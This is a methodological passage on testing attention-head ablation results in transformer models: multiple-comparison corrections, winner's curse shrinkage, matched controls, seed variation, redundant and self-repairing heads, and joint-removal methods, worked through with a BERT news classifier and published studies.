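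Adding more texts after a p-value of 0.15 and testing again raises the probability of getting a favourable result by chance. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this and proposes confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid however often the analyst looks. The simplest confidence sequences are far too wide for a small test set. Even Hoeffding's bound, their counterpart for a single look, would give an interval of 17 points each way on 250 texts. Versions that adapt to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times less data in Asiaee's experiments, but fixing the number of texts in advance is usually easier.

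### The cost of searching

With 144 heads and four classes, the analyst runs 576 tests. If no head had any effect on recall, about $576 \times 0.05 \approx 29$ tests would still pass at the 5% level. Fewer would pass with McNemar's exact test, because it can't reach 5% with fewer than six changed texts. The false positives would also tend to cluster. Removing any one of many heads changes the predicted label of a text close to the decision boundary, so a few such texts can make a whole group of heads look important.

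The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here to $0.05/576 \approx 0.00009$. With no newly right texts, a cell then needs at least 15 newly wrong ones, a drop of 6.0 points. With three newly right texts, it needs at least 24 newly wrong ones. Head 4 of layer 9 passes this threshold easily, so chance in the choice of texts doesn't explain its effect. If 42 Science texts became wrong and none became right, the p-value is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$. Even with 60 newly wrong and 18 newly right, it is about two in a million.

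Bonferroni suits a claim about one head, but it misses many modest effects. For a map of all the heads that matter, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false findings instead. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank $k$ at which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{576} \times 0.05,$$

and accepts the first $k$ cells. If 20 cells qualify, the threshold is 0.0017, twenty times the Bonferroni threshold. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) combined this correction with a paired bootstrap for three interventions on six language models. Of the 18 results, 14 remained significant. Two of the four failures came from a model whose measured rate was already at its ceiling of 100%.

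The number of tests has to include every test the analyst ran. Trying two replacement values and three measures turns 576 tests into 3,456, even if the final table shows only one combination.

### Why the largest drop is too large

The measured size of a drop can be misleading even when the drop passes a corrected test. *MUSE* (2025) describes this as the winner's curse, in which effects chosen for being large tend to overestimate the true effect. Suppose ten heads each have a true Science drop of 3 points and the standard error is 1.4. The largest of the ten measured drops will average about 5.2 points, but the same head would average 3 on new texts. If all 576 true drops were zero, the largest measured drop would still average a little over 4 points, assuming independent errors of that size.

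Shrinkage corrects for this by pulling each estimate towards the average of all heads. In its simplest form, the analyst multiplies a head's distance from that average by

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true drops and $\sigma$ the standard error. With $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 1.4$ and an average of zero, a measured drop of 5 points shrinks to 1.7. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, developed a version with a separate factor for each experiment, for online trials at Meta, where selected results had shown the same inflation and invalid confidence intervals. No correction is best for every purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared methods for reducing bias, reducing average error and obtaining valid intervals, and found that the right choice depends on the aim and on how large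 the effects are.

### Selecting on one half, measuring on the other

Splitting the data avoids most of these corrections. The analyst divides the texts of each class into a discovery half and a held-out half, runs all 144 ablations on the discovery half, and picks the head with the largest effect on Science. The analyst then reports only that head's drop on the held-out half. Noise that inflated the head's effect on the discovery half doesn't carry over, and there is only one test because only one head and one class are involved.

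Splitting the texts in half makes the estimate less precise. With 125 Science texts in each half, the standard error in the example rises from 1.4 to about 2 points. Swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the precision. If the swap selects a different head, the ranking was already unstable. The analyst also has to choose the replacement value, the measure and the number of heads before looking at the held-out half, and keep copies of the same story in the same half.

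A held-out drop can still be general damage, which would appear just as reliably on new texts.

### Controls that do similar damage

A random control shows the effect of removing arbitrary heads, but it can be too lenient because the rest of the network depends on some layers more than others. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared its rankings of heads with five random orderings, which matched the number of removed heads but not their layers. If a ranking favours early layers, this comparison cannot separate the importance of the heads from that of their layers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) included a control that drew random heads from chosen layers.

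In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) defines matched controls more strictly, as non-candidate heads from the candidates' layers, with the same number from each layer. Xu also removes every head in those layers to see how much damage that does in total. In a small language model that Xu trained to retrieve a code word from a text, removing four heads from the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%. Removing four other heads from the same layer left accuracy unchanged, so general damage to that layer can't account for the drop.

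One control head is rarely enough. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, put a frozen layer of the language model Gemma 4 31B inside an agent that handles cubes in a simulated environment. Over 30 attempts, removing head 28 of layer 26 lowered the success rate from 63.3% to 10.0%, while removing a control head from the same layer lowered it to 46.7%. Removing the selected head therefore appeared to do 3.2 times as much damage. But removing each of the 32 heads in turn lowered the success rate by an average of 25.9 points, and the control ranked 23rd in damage. The selected head did about twice as much damage as the average head, and three others did more. Bektursun then retrained the agent with five random seeds, and the ratio of the selected head's damage to the original control's averaged 1.82, with a low of 1.17.

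The result weakened further, to a ratio of 1.2, against a control whose block of the output projection had a similar norm. Ablating larger contributions does more general damage, so the analyst should look for controls whose contributions $W_O^h z^h$ are about as long as the candidate's.

The number of available controls also limits the p-value. If $k$ of $B$ controls do at least as much damage as the candidate, the usual estimate is

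$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}.$$

Layer 9 of the news classifier has only 11 heads besides head 4, so the p-value can't fall below $1/12 = 0.083$, even if ablating head 4 causes the largest drop. Adding the heads of layers 8 and 10 gives 35 controls and a minimum of 0.028, but the added heads are a looser match. Showing the control drops individually is often more informative than reducing them to a p-value.

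Sets of heads allow many more combinations than single heads, and the spread of their results matters as much as the average. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a 16-head transformer to separate two kinds of particle jet, then kept six selected heads and zeroed the other ten. The AUC was 0.953, against an average of 0.869 for 200 random sets of six. Eight of the random sets did as well or better, so the selected set was unusually good but not unique.

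### A replicated effect that was not specific

Huang combined held-out selection, both kinds of control and a comparison task. Huang compared the five heads that ranked highest on one half of the word-copying sequences with 1,000 draws of five heads for each control, measuring all effects on the other half. The random draws came from all heads, while the layer-matched draws excluded the candidates. Effects are in nats of log-probability, and specificity is the effect on copying minus the effect on sums:

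| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out effect, selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Held-out effect, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Held-out effect, layer-matched heads | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Specificity, selected heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Specificity, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p-value for the effect, against either control | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| p-value for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

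On GPT-2 small, the bootstrap interval for the selected heads ran from 0.353 to 0.474 nats. The middle 90% of the layer-matched draws lay between 0.001 and 0.098. None of the 1,000 draws reached the selected heads' effect, so the p-value is 1/1,001, the smallest possible with that many draws.

That p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. The effects of all 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. When a ranking is that stable, the top five heads in one half will be at or near the top in the other, and hardly any other set of five can have a higher average. Huang's draws also averaged effects already measured for single heads, so they didn't test removing heads together. The comparison does show that the large effects are real and repeatable on new sequences. But every network with a stable ranking has a top five, so the size of the gap, about eight times the layer-matched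 average, is more informative than the p-value.

Specificity was a harder test because Huang had not selected the heads for it. Removing the selected GPT-2 heads raised the loss on sums by about 0.273 nats (0.412 − 0.139), compared with 0.018 for random heads. The selected heads did about 14 times the average damage of random heads on copying and about 15 times on sums, as one would expect of heads that matter for nearly everything. Four of the five were in the first two layers, whose output all later layers use.

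Some random sets harmed copying more than sums and others did the reverse, so the middle 90% of their specificities ran from −0.130 to 0.163, a range that includes the selected heads' 0.139. Huang had committed in advance to a single rerun with 500 examples per task. In that rerun, the effect again exceeded both controls at p = 0.001, but specificity fell to 0.056 nats and its p-value rose to 0.274. This removes the grounds for calling the selected heads copying heads, though it doesn't prove that they are equally important for both tasks. The model also gets every sum wrong, so a fall in log-probability on sums is a poor measure of lost arithmetic ability.

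On DistilGPT2, the same calculation gives about seven times the damage from random ablation on copying, but less than twice on sums. The method found a specific effect there, so the test can be passed, even though the method failed it on GPT-2 small.

For the news classifier, the analyst can bootstrap head 4's specificity for Science by resampling texts within each class, and compare it with the specificity of the matched controls. Naming the comparison classes beforehand matters because a head that is unremarkable against all three other classes may still look specific against the one it happens to affect least.

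### A case without controls

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Fine-Tuned Vision Transformers on Distorted Images*, Bahador (2025) draws conclusions that go beyond the ablation results. Bahador fine-tuned an image transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads on 100,000 synthetic spectrograms, which are pictures of sound frequencies over time. Each contained a chirp, a tone of changing pitch, along with irrelevant axis labels, titles and colour bars. Removing one head at a time raised the loss by an average of 0.11% in the first three layers (standard deviation 0.09%) and 0.34% in layer 6 (standard deviation 0.02%). Bahador took this as evidence that deeper heads matter more to the task. Bahador also used these results, together with attention maps, to argue that heads specialise in chirps, text, edges or colour bars.

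The model predicts three numbers (the chirp's start time, start frequency and end frequency) rather than classes, and its loss is the mean squared error, so the results can't support any claim about class-specific heads. The nearest equivalent would be a separate error for each output, which might show, for example, that a head matters for start time but not for frequency.

The effects are also tiny. A 0.34% rise in squared error is a rise of about 0.17% in typical error, so an average miss of 100 milliseconds would become 100.17. "Three times as much" is correct as a ratio, but both numbers are close to zero. Bahador reports no confidence intervals, random or matched controls, held-out selection or repeated fine-tuning runs. The standard deviations can't replace these because they appear to measure how much heads within a layer differ, not how much the results would change with other images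 or another run.

If that is what they describe, the difference between the layers may well be real for this model, since the heads of layer 6 all lie close to 0.34%. But the same small spread is evidence against specialisation within the layer. Head 4 of layer 6 stands out as a chirp detector in the attention maps, yet ablating any head in that layer had almost the same effect. Layer 6 may simply write larger vectors than the early layers.

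To support the reading, Bahador would need to identify chirp heads from the maps of one set of images and remove them on another, measuring the error on each output separately. Removing these heads should do more harm than removing others from the same layer that write equally large vectors, and the comparison should use paired intervals and several fine-tuning runs. The removal method also needs checking, because Bahador set the query, key and value weights to zero, which leaves any value bias in place. LoRA fine-tuning also added small trained matrices to the original query and value weights, and these have to be zero too.

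### Other fine-tuning runs

More test texts can't show whether a result depends on one particular fine-tuning run. The random seed typically sets the starting weights of the classification layer, the order of the training examples and the units that dropout switches off. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) found that changing only the seed could alter performance considerably, especially on small datasets. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found the same pattern over five seeds. The standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points on RTE (variance 18.22) but about 0.3 points on a much larger set of question pairs (variance 0.07).

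In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on nine language tasks with five seeds each. In every run, they estimated each head's importance from how sensitive the loss was to it. They then removed the least important heads and feed-forward blocks in steps for as long as the model kept at least 90% of its performance. If a head's importance came mainly from pre-training, the same heads should have survived in every run.

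The runs mostly did not agree on which heads survived. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when all runs agree, was between 0.15 and 0.32. If half the heads survived in each run, two runs would agree on 50% of heads by chance, and these kappa values would correspond to agreement on 58% to 66%. Prasanna and colleagues also cite a Cochran Q test, but kappa is the better evidence because the Q test compares how many heads survive in each run, not which ones. They attribute the instability to most heads having similarly low importance scores, so that the procedure could have removed any of them with about equal success.

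Some of the selected parts were stable across runs. For most tasks, the heads and feed-forward blocks that survived in all five runs held only 10–26% of the model's weights, but keeping only these parts lowered performance by just 10 points or so on average. But random selections of the same size as the surviving networks mostly did as well, even though Prasanna and colleagues selected and tested on the same data, which should have favoured the selected networks. The study didn't measure effects on single classes, and a head whose removal causes a drop as large as 16.8 points could be more stable than the many heads with drops near zero.

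Newer studies of head stability vary the pre-training seed instead. This makes heads harder to compare across models, because the heads in a layer are interchangeable before training and any of them can end up with a given function. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, therefore matched each head to the one with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of another model. In an eight-layer model, average similarity was close to 1.0 in the first layer but fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. In deeper layers, less stable heads tended to be more important. Xu pre-trained the small code-word model with six seeds, and all six learned the task with different heads. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) likewise found that heads attending to the preceding token formed in different places in different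 runs.

Rai and Ganguly report the opposite for their jet classifier, where the same numbered heads ranked highest across five training seeds. This would be surprising if each seed also gave the model different starting weights, so it needs an explanation before it counts as evidence that the task determines which heads matter.

Fine-tuning runs from the same pre-trained weights don't have this numbering problem, because head 4 of layer 9 starts out identical in every run and the analyst can compare it directly. Suppose five runs give Science drops of 16.8, 3.2, 11.6, 0.8 and 7.6 points. The analyst chose this head based on the first run, so selection inflates that drop and only the other four give a fair estimate. Their average is 5.8 points, with a 95% interval from about −1.8 to 13.4. The first model still depends on head 4 for many Science texts, but the analyst couldn't conclude from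 these runs that fine-tuning BERT on news generally makes that head important for science. The analyst should also repeat the full sweep in each run, since another head may have the largest Science drop there.

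## Heads that duplicate or compensate for one another

Even if a class drop holds up on new texts and exceeds every matched control, it measures only what the model loses when one head is removed and the other 143 stay in place. That loss can be much smaller or much larger than the head's contribution to recognising the class.

Suppose two heads in the news classifier each add 1.5 to the margin of a Science text, and the margin is 2. Removing either head alone leaves 0.5, so the model still labels the text correctly. Removing both leaves −1, so the model mislabels it. If every Science text were like this one, the class drop would be zero for each head alone and 100 points for the pair.

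Removing a single head can also make it seem to carry more class information than it does. Suppose a head in layer 3 marks where the headline ends, in the same way for all four classes, and a head in layer 10 uses this mark to find the technical terms that follow in science stories. Without the layer 3 head, the later head attends to the wrong words and Science recall falls. Recall for the other classes doesn't change, because the model recognises them without the mark. The drop is selective and no control from layer 3 reproduces it, yet the removed head's output contains no information about the class.

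### Direct and indirect effects

A head can affect the class scores by two routes:

- head → residual stream → class scores (direct effect)
- head → later heads and feed-forward networks → class scores (indirect effect)

*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong et al., 2023) describes how to measure a head's direct effect on the model's scores and its indirect effect through later components. Ordinary ablation replaces the head's output during the run, so it measures the total effect, which combines the two. To measure the direct effect, the analyst runs the intact model and replaces the head's contribution only at the end, just before the model computes its scores. To measure the indirect effect, the analyst replaces the output during the run and restores the original contribution at the end, so that only the response of later components remains.

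If the analyst measures falls in margin and holds the scale of the layer normalisation fixed, the direct and indirect falls add up to the total:

| Head | Direct fall | Indirect fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks the end of the headline | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Has a duplicate | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Later components compensate | 1.5 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Falls in recall don't add up in this way. BERT also normalises after every addition, so each later layer rescales the head's contribution. The analyst has to carry the contribution through those layers using the scales recorded in the intact run.

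A head's apparent function can depend on whether we measure its direct or indirect effect. Gould and colleagues studied a head in the language model Pythia-1.4B that turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2". In the cases from ordinary text where ablating this head raised the model's loss, incrementing accounted for 38.2% of the added loss by direct effect, but only 6.5% by indirect effect. The same head also helped to complete acronyms and copy earlier words. A classifier's head may likewise have several functions, and a drop on Science may come from any of them.

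### Redundancy in fine-tuned BERT

The study by Michel and colleagues made the redundancy of heads widely known. They gave every head a mask variable $\xi_h$, which is either 0 or 1:

$$\operatorname{MHAtt}(x, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \operatorname{Att}_h(x, q).$$

Here $\operatorname{Att}_h(x,q)$ is head $h$'s contribution, after the output projection, to the layer's update for the query $q$. With all masks at 1, the layer works normally. Setting $\xi_h = 0$ replaces head $h$'s contribution with zeros.

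A BERT-base model fine-tuned on MultiNLI decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its heads could be removed individually without much harm, and removing some others raised accuracy. In the encoder of a translation model, only 8 of 96 heads had a statistically significant effect on quality when removed one at a time, and for four of those eight, removal improved the translations.

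Next, they removed all heads of a layer except one, using 5,000 training examples to choose which head to keep. BERT's accuracy changed by between −0.96 and +0.07 points, depending on the layer, and none of the changes was significant at the 1% level. Because the test did not include removing the last head as well, it cannot establish that one head per layer can replace all twelve. All the heads in the layer might have been dispensable, including the one that was kept.

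The test also treated only one layer at a time. Removing heads from all layers together lowers accuracy more than the single-layer results suggest. The twelve single-layer changes add up to a loss of 3.5 points, but when Michel and colleagues removed heads from all layers together, accuracy fell sharply beyond the 40% mentioned earlier. Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, kept 10% of the heads on the same task, slightly more than one per layer on average. Accuracy was about 60% with their own ranking of heads and about 40% with a ranking by Michel and colleagues' method. The task has three classes, so random guessing would score about 33%. The other layers can evidently make up for the heads missing from one layer, but only while they still have most of their own.

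Voita and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion about translation models at the same time. They traced relevance scores back from the output to find the important heads, and looked for recognisable functions such as attending to neighbouring positions, rare words or syntactically related words. They also pruned heads by gradient descent on the masks, an early form of the learned gates described below.

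For their own pruning, Michel and colleagues ranked heads by how sensitive the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is to each mask:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|.$$

This gave a better pruning order than the accuracy changes from removing single heads. Hao and colleagues likewise found that, on four fine-tuned classifiers, single-head accuracy changes gave a much worse order than their attribution scores. Redundancy could explain this, but so could noise, since they estimated every measure from 200 examples, on which accuracy can only change in steps of 0.5 percentage points. The sensitivity $I_h$ does not solve the problem of duplicates either, because it is computed for each head with all the others present. If either of two heads is enough, a small change to one hardly affects the loss.

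The choice of heads matters far more than their number. Michel and colleagues could safely remove 40% of the heads, about 58, on MultiNLI and up to 60% on a sentiment task. Accuracy collapsed when Hao and colleagues removed only 24 heads, the two with the highest attribution scores in each layer.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Each of the two Science heads in the first example does the same thing whether or not the other is present. Some components instead change their output when another is ablated. Wang and colleagues (2022) found such a case in GPT-2 small, on sentences like "When Alice and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model has to supply "Alice". Heads they called name movers copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When these are ablated, other heads, called backup name movers, take over much of the copying. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called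 the wider phenomenon the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it as self-repair.

Self-repair can occur without a backup component that activates only when another is removed. Suppose a later feed-forward network subtracts 0.4 from the Science margin for every point that earlier heads add. Removing a head that adds 1.5 also removes the 0.6 that the network would have subtracted in response, so the margin falls by only 0.9, as in the last row of the table above. A later head can also shift its attention when the residual stream no longer contains something it would have responded to. Freezing the attention patterns, as described earlier, prevents this shift but not the feed-forward network's compensation.

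Layer normalisation compensates in a simpler way. Suppose the final vector has a component of 6 along the direction that separates Science from its closest rival and a component of 8 at right angles to it, giving a length of 10. The head under study supplies 3 of the 6. Removing it leaves components of 3 and 8 and a length of 8.54. Normalisation stretches the vector back to length 10, which raises the margin from 3 to 3.5 and restores 17% of the head's direct contribution.

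This kind of repair affects margins much more than recall. The final normalisation multiplies the whole vector by one positive number, so, apart from the effect of learned constants, it can't change which class scores highest. A text whose margin would have turned negative stays misclassified. Normalisation in earlier layers can change the predicted class because it alters the inputs of everything that follows.

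All these mechanisms are possible in fine-tuned classifiers, which contain the same kinds of components, but they may not be as strong there. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of words at every position, while the news classifier chooses among four labels at [CLS]. If a head in the classifier's last layer is ablated, only one feed-forward network and the normalisation can compensate. Dropout, however, favours redundancy because it tends to spread evidence across units, as it did for Zhou and colleagues.

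Michel and colleagues and Hao and colleagues showed that fine-tuned classifiers contain redundant heads. Accuracy after pruning can't show whether this redundancy comes from duplicates or from self-repair, because both can preserve accuracy when a head is removed. To distinguish them in the news classifier, the analyst can record what each later component adds directly to the Science margin, with and without the candidate head. A duplicate adds the same amount in both runs, while a backup head adds more after the removal.

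### Four heads removed together

The small code-word model from Xu's study shows how much a sweep of single heads can miss. The paper gives two sets of accuracies for the removal of four first-layer heads. The fall from about 96% to 20% reported earlier comes from its summary figure. The detailed results for the same stage of training start from a lower accuracy and also cover each head alone:

| Removed from the first layer | Accuracy | Drop (points) | Loss on ordinary text |
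|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.3% | – | 1.706 |
| Head 3 | 83.1% | 1.2 | 1.712 |
| Head 6 | 80.7% | 3.6 | 1.740 |
| Head 14 | 77.2% | 7.1 | 1.715 |
| Head 15 | 59.6% | 24.7 | 1.725 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 | 1.823 |
| Four matched controls | 84.7% | −0.4 | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads | 12.9% | 71.4 | 3.963 |

The four single drops add up to 36.6 points, little more than half of the joint drop. Someone looking only at single removals would have found head 15 and probably dismissed head 3. When the model has to repeat the code word, each of the four heads puts 14% to 27% of its attention on that word, while no other head in the layer puts more than about 6% on it.

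Removing several heads together can lower accuracy by more than the sum of the single drops even when each head contributes separately to the margin, as in the example of the two Science heads. A larger joint drop therefore doesn't by itself prove that the heads interact. If the margins follow a normal distribution and each removal lowers every example's margin equally, the four single drops imply an accuracy of about 42% after the joint removal. The measured accuracy is far lower, at 15.1%, so this effect of the decision threshold probably explains only part of the gap. The four heads are in one layer, so removing one cannot change the outputs of the others, and any active compensation must come from later layers.

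Removing the whole layer row lowered accuracy by 71.4 points, only 2.2 more than removing the four heads, but the loss on ordinary text more than doubled. From that result alone, one couldn't tell whether a few heads retrieve the code word or the model had broken down. Xu concludes that the other 12 heads contribute essentially nothing to the task. This doesn't quite follow, because accuracy had little room left to fall once the four were removed. Removing the other 12 and keeping the four would test the conclusion better.

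A second copy of the model, which Xu trained from a different seed, shows the opposite pattern. Removing four heads from its last two layers lowered accuracy from 52.6% to 27.3%, and removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of the first layer instead lowered it to 25.1%. These drops add up to 52.8 points, slightly more than the model's original accuracy, so the two sets can't be making separate contributions of that size. They may be successive steps in one computation, so that breaking either step ruins the same answers. However, the comparison has no matched control from this copy's first layer, so part of the second drop could be general damage.

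### What different methods report

Two small cases make it easier to compare ways of handling such interactions. In one, either of two heads is enough for a correct answer. In the other, the model needs both. The result is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

| Method | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one head at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Remove both together | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |
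| Remove a random 75% of heads and fit contributions | 0.75 each | 0.25 each |
| Learn gates under pressure to remove heads | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |

Removing both heads gives the same result in both cases, so the analyst also needs the single removals to see how the heads combine. An interaction term can summarise this. It is the joint fall minus the sum of the two single falls, which is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second. Measuring it in margins avoids distortion from the decision threshold.

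### Random removal and fitted contributions

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, turned to random removals because ablating single heads had shown so little. The models' task was to name the main object in a picture. The researchers blocked image information from flowing through one head at a time by replacing the keys and values of the image tokens with averages over 100 images. This removes less than a full head ablation because the rest of the head stays intact. In 80% of cases with LLaVA-1.5-7B, no single head accounted for more than 5% of the difference in the answer's score.

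They then blocked a random 75% of the heads, repeated this 10,000 times for each image, and fitted a linear model to the results:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) = b + \sum_h \theta_h x_h.$$

Here $x_h$ is 1 if head $h$ is intact and 0 if it is blocked, and $\hat{\pi}$ is the predicted score of the answer, scaled to be 0 with all heads blocked and 1 with none blocked. The coefficient $\theta_h$ estimates how much head $h$ adds on average across many different sets of remaining heads, which makes duplicates visible. If either of two heads is enough, removing one matters whenever the other is already missing, which is the case in 75% of the runs.

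In all ten models that Kim and colleagues tested, the fit explained on average more than 77% of the variation in the score. Turning heads on in order of their coefficients restored the answer with fewer heads than turning them on in an order based on single ablations. Destroying the answer took many more heads than restoring it, which suggests that other heads could serve the same function. The method worked best when more than half of the heads were turned off.

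Pictures of the same object tended to produce similar coefficients, and related objects lay close together on a two-dimensional map. This is the most interesting result for a class-by-class analysis, although the map is only visual evidence. Researchers could use the same method to compare the coefficients of Science texts with those of other news.

Fitting the coefficients took about 0.81 hours per image on a graphics processor, or about 160 hours for 200 images. BERT-base is far smaller and would be much faster. The coefficients also describe a model with three-quarters of its heads impaired, which is a harder problem. A head whose function depends on many others will look unimportant in such a model, as the "both needed" case shows. The fitted contributions are therefore a useful complement to single removals, which overrate such heads.

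### Learned gates

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, replaced the on–off mask with a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ before the output projection. The model's own weights stay frozen. Gradient descent finds the gates that minimise

$$-\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h}),$$

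where the first term rewards correct predictions and $\sigma^{-1}$ is an inverse sigmoid, clipped so that the second term stays small. They first fitted the gates with $\lambda = 0$. Starting from that result, they fitted them again with a positive $\lambda$, which pushes gates towards 1, and with a negative $\lambda$, which pushes them towards 0.

A head helps with the task if its gate stays open under both pressure to keep heads and pressure to remove them, and interferes if its gate stays closed under both. If the gate opens under the first and closes under the second, Nam and colleagues call the head irrelevant, but "dispensable" would be more accurate. When either of two heads is enough, pressure to remove heads can close one gate and leave the other open, and which one closes may depend on the random seed.

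Nam and colleagues' results on four Llama 3 language models are consistent with this. Across ten seeds and three kinds of task, 84.0% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run. On syntax questions, 68% to 73% of a model's heads helped in at least one run, but no more than 1.5% helped in all ten. On mathematics, 18% to 38% helped in all ten. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. Some of the variation could also come from unstable fitting, so showing convincingly that two sets are alternatives would require keeping only one set at a time and checking that the model can still do the task.

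The method adds only one parameter per head and takes minutes even on models with billions of parameters. A news classifier would need gates for 144 heads, with the loss computed on class labels instead of next words. The analyst should include texts from all four classes, because if the data contain only Science texts, the gates can reduce the loss by making the model label everything "Science". Closing a gate is also a form of zero ablation, so a gate may stay open only because later layers depend on the head's constant output.

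A contrastive version of the method fits gates that preserve one task and destroy another. In one test, the gates preserved learning from examples and suppressed instruction following. When the model had to form singular and plural words, accuracy fell from 98% to 92% with examples and from 98% to 0% with instructions. With the aims reversed, accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also dropped to 21% with instructions, so the two abilities seem to share some heads. One could use the same idea to preserve World, Sport and Business while suppressing Science, but gates that merely lower the Science score for every text would also achieve this, so the checks for a shift in the class scores apply here too.

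### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the average Science margin when only the heads in set $S$ are intact. The analyst adds the heads back in a random order and records how much the margin changes when head $h$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average change over all orders:

$$\phi_h = \mathbb{E}_{\text{orders}}\bigl[v(P_h \cup \{h\}) - v(P_h)\bigr],$$

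where $P_h$ is the set of heads that come before $h$. The values of all heads add up exactly to the difference between the intact model and the model with no heads.

In both small cases above, each head arrives second in half of the orders, so all four values are 0.5. The method divides the credit fairly but doesn't distinguish duplicates from successive steps. Exact values for 144 heads would require testing $2^{144}$ sets of heads, about $2 \times 10^{43}$, so the analyst has to sample orders. Sampling 200 orders takes 28,800 runs over the test texts. About half of those runs use models that lack most of their heads, and the pruning results for BERT suggest that many such models barely work. Much of a head's value can therefore come from partly restoring a broken model.

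### Costs, and what a layer row locates

These are the costs for the news classifier, in addition to one run with the intact model:

| Method | Runs over the test texts |
|---|---|
| Each layer row | 12 |
| Head 4 of layer 9 together with each other head | 143 |
| Each head alone | 144 |
| Every pair of heads | 10,296 |
| Random removals, as many as in Kim and colleagues' study | 10,000 |
| Shapley values from 200 orders | 28,800 |
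| Learned gates | Three fits of 144 gates per seed |

Layer rows are the easiest place to look for duplicate heads within a layer. If removing all of a layer's heads lowers Science recall by 30 points, but removing no single head lowers it by more than 2, several heads are probably doing similar work, or the removal is large enough to cause general damage. Recall on the other classes helps distinguish these explanations. The drop shows that the model depends on the layer's attention output, but not which heads are responsible or whether the class information originates there. The layer may only have moved information from earlier layers to [CLS].

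A layer row with no drop is equally ambiguous, because the residual stream carries earlier information past the missing heads and heads in later layers can supply the same evidence. Michel and colleagues' results suggest this for BERT, where any single layer could lose eleven heads, but the layers could not all lose them at once.

The most useful extra step for head 4 of layer 9 is to repeat the sweep with that head already removed. Suppose removing head 7 of layer 10 alone lowers the Science score by 0.8 points, but removing it after head 4 raises the total drop from 16.8 to 41.2 points. That 24.4-point increase strongly suggests that head 7 supplies similar evidence or takes over when head 4 is missing. Because the analyst picked the largest of 143 results, the pair needs its own test on held-out texts. Removing head 4 together with matched control heads from layer 10 would show whether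 any further damage to that layer has the same effect.

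## Testing whether the head carries information about the class

Ablating heads singly, in pairs or by layer row measures what the model loses without their outputs, but does not examine the outputs themselves. Ablating the head that marks the end of the headline can cause a large class drop that passes every check so far, even though the head's output carries no information about the text's class. To test whether head 4 of layer 9 carries information about science news, and whether the model uses it, the analyst can refit the classification layer without the head, try to predict the class from the head's output alone, measure what that output adds to each class score, and insert the output into the model's run on a text of another class.

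### Refitting the classification layer without the head

The analyst keeps the head ablated, freezes every other weight and runs the training texts through the model. The analyst trains a new classification layer on the final [CLS] vectors and uses it to label the test texts. If Science recall recovers, the vectors still contained enough information to recognise Science texts, and recall had fallen because the old class vectors no longer suited them. If recall stays low, the final vectors have lost something that a linear classifier needs. Refitting only the class constants first, as described earlier, shows how much of the recovery comes from undoing a simple shift in the scores.

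The intact model needs the same refit for comparison, since a new layer may do slightly better or worse than the original. The difference can be small. In *Unified CNNs and transformers underlying learning mechanism reveals multi-head attention modus vivendi*, physicists at Bar-Ilan University used an image transformer that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-100 into 100 classes with 80.9% accuracy. It has seven blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward network. When they froze all seven blocks and trained a new read-out (a pooling step and a classification layer), accuracy was 81.1%.

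They also trained a new read-out on the output of the sixth block, leaving out the seventh block and all its heads, and accuracy was still 79.7%. Tzach and colleagues, from the same group, left out the last block of a six-block BERT that they had fine-tuned on FewRel, a task of recognising 64 kinds of relation in short texts. Accuracy fell only from 64% to 63%. These accuracies measure what a new read-out can extract, which may be far more than the original read-out would have used.

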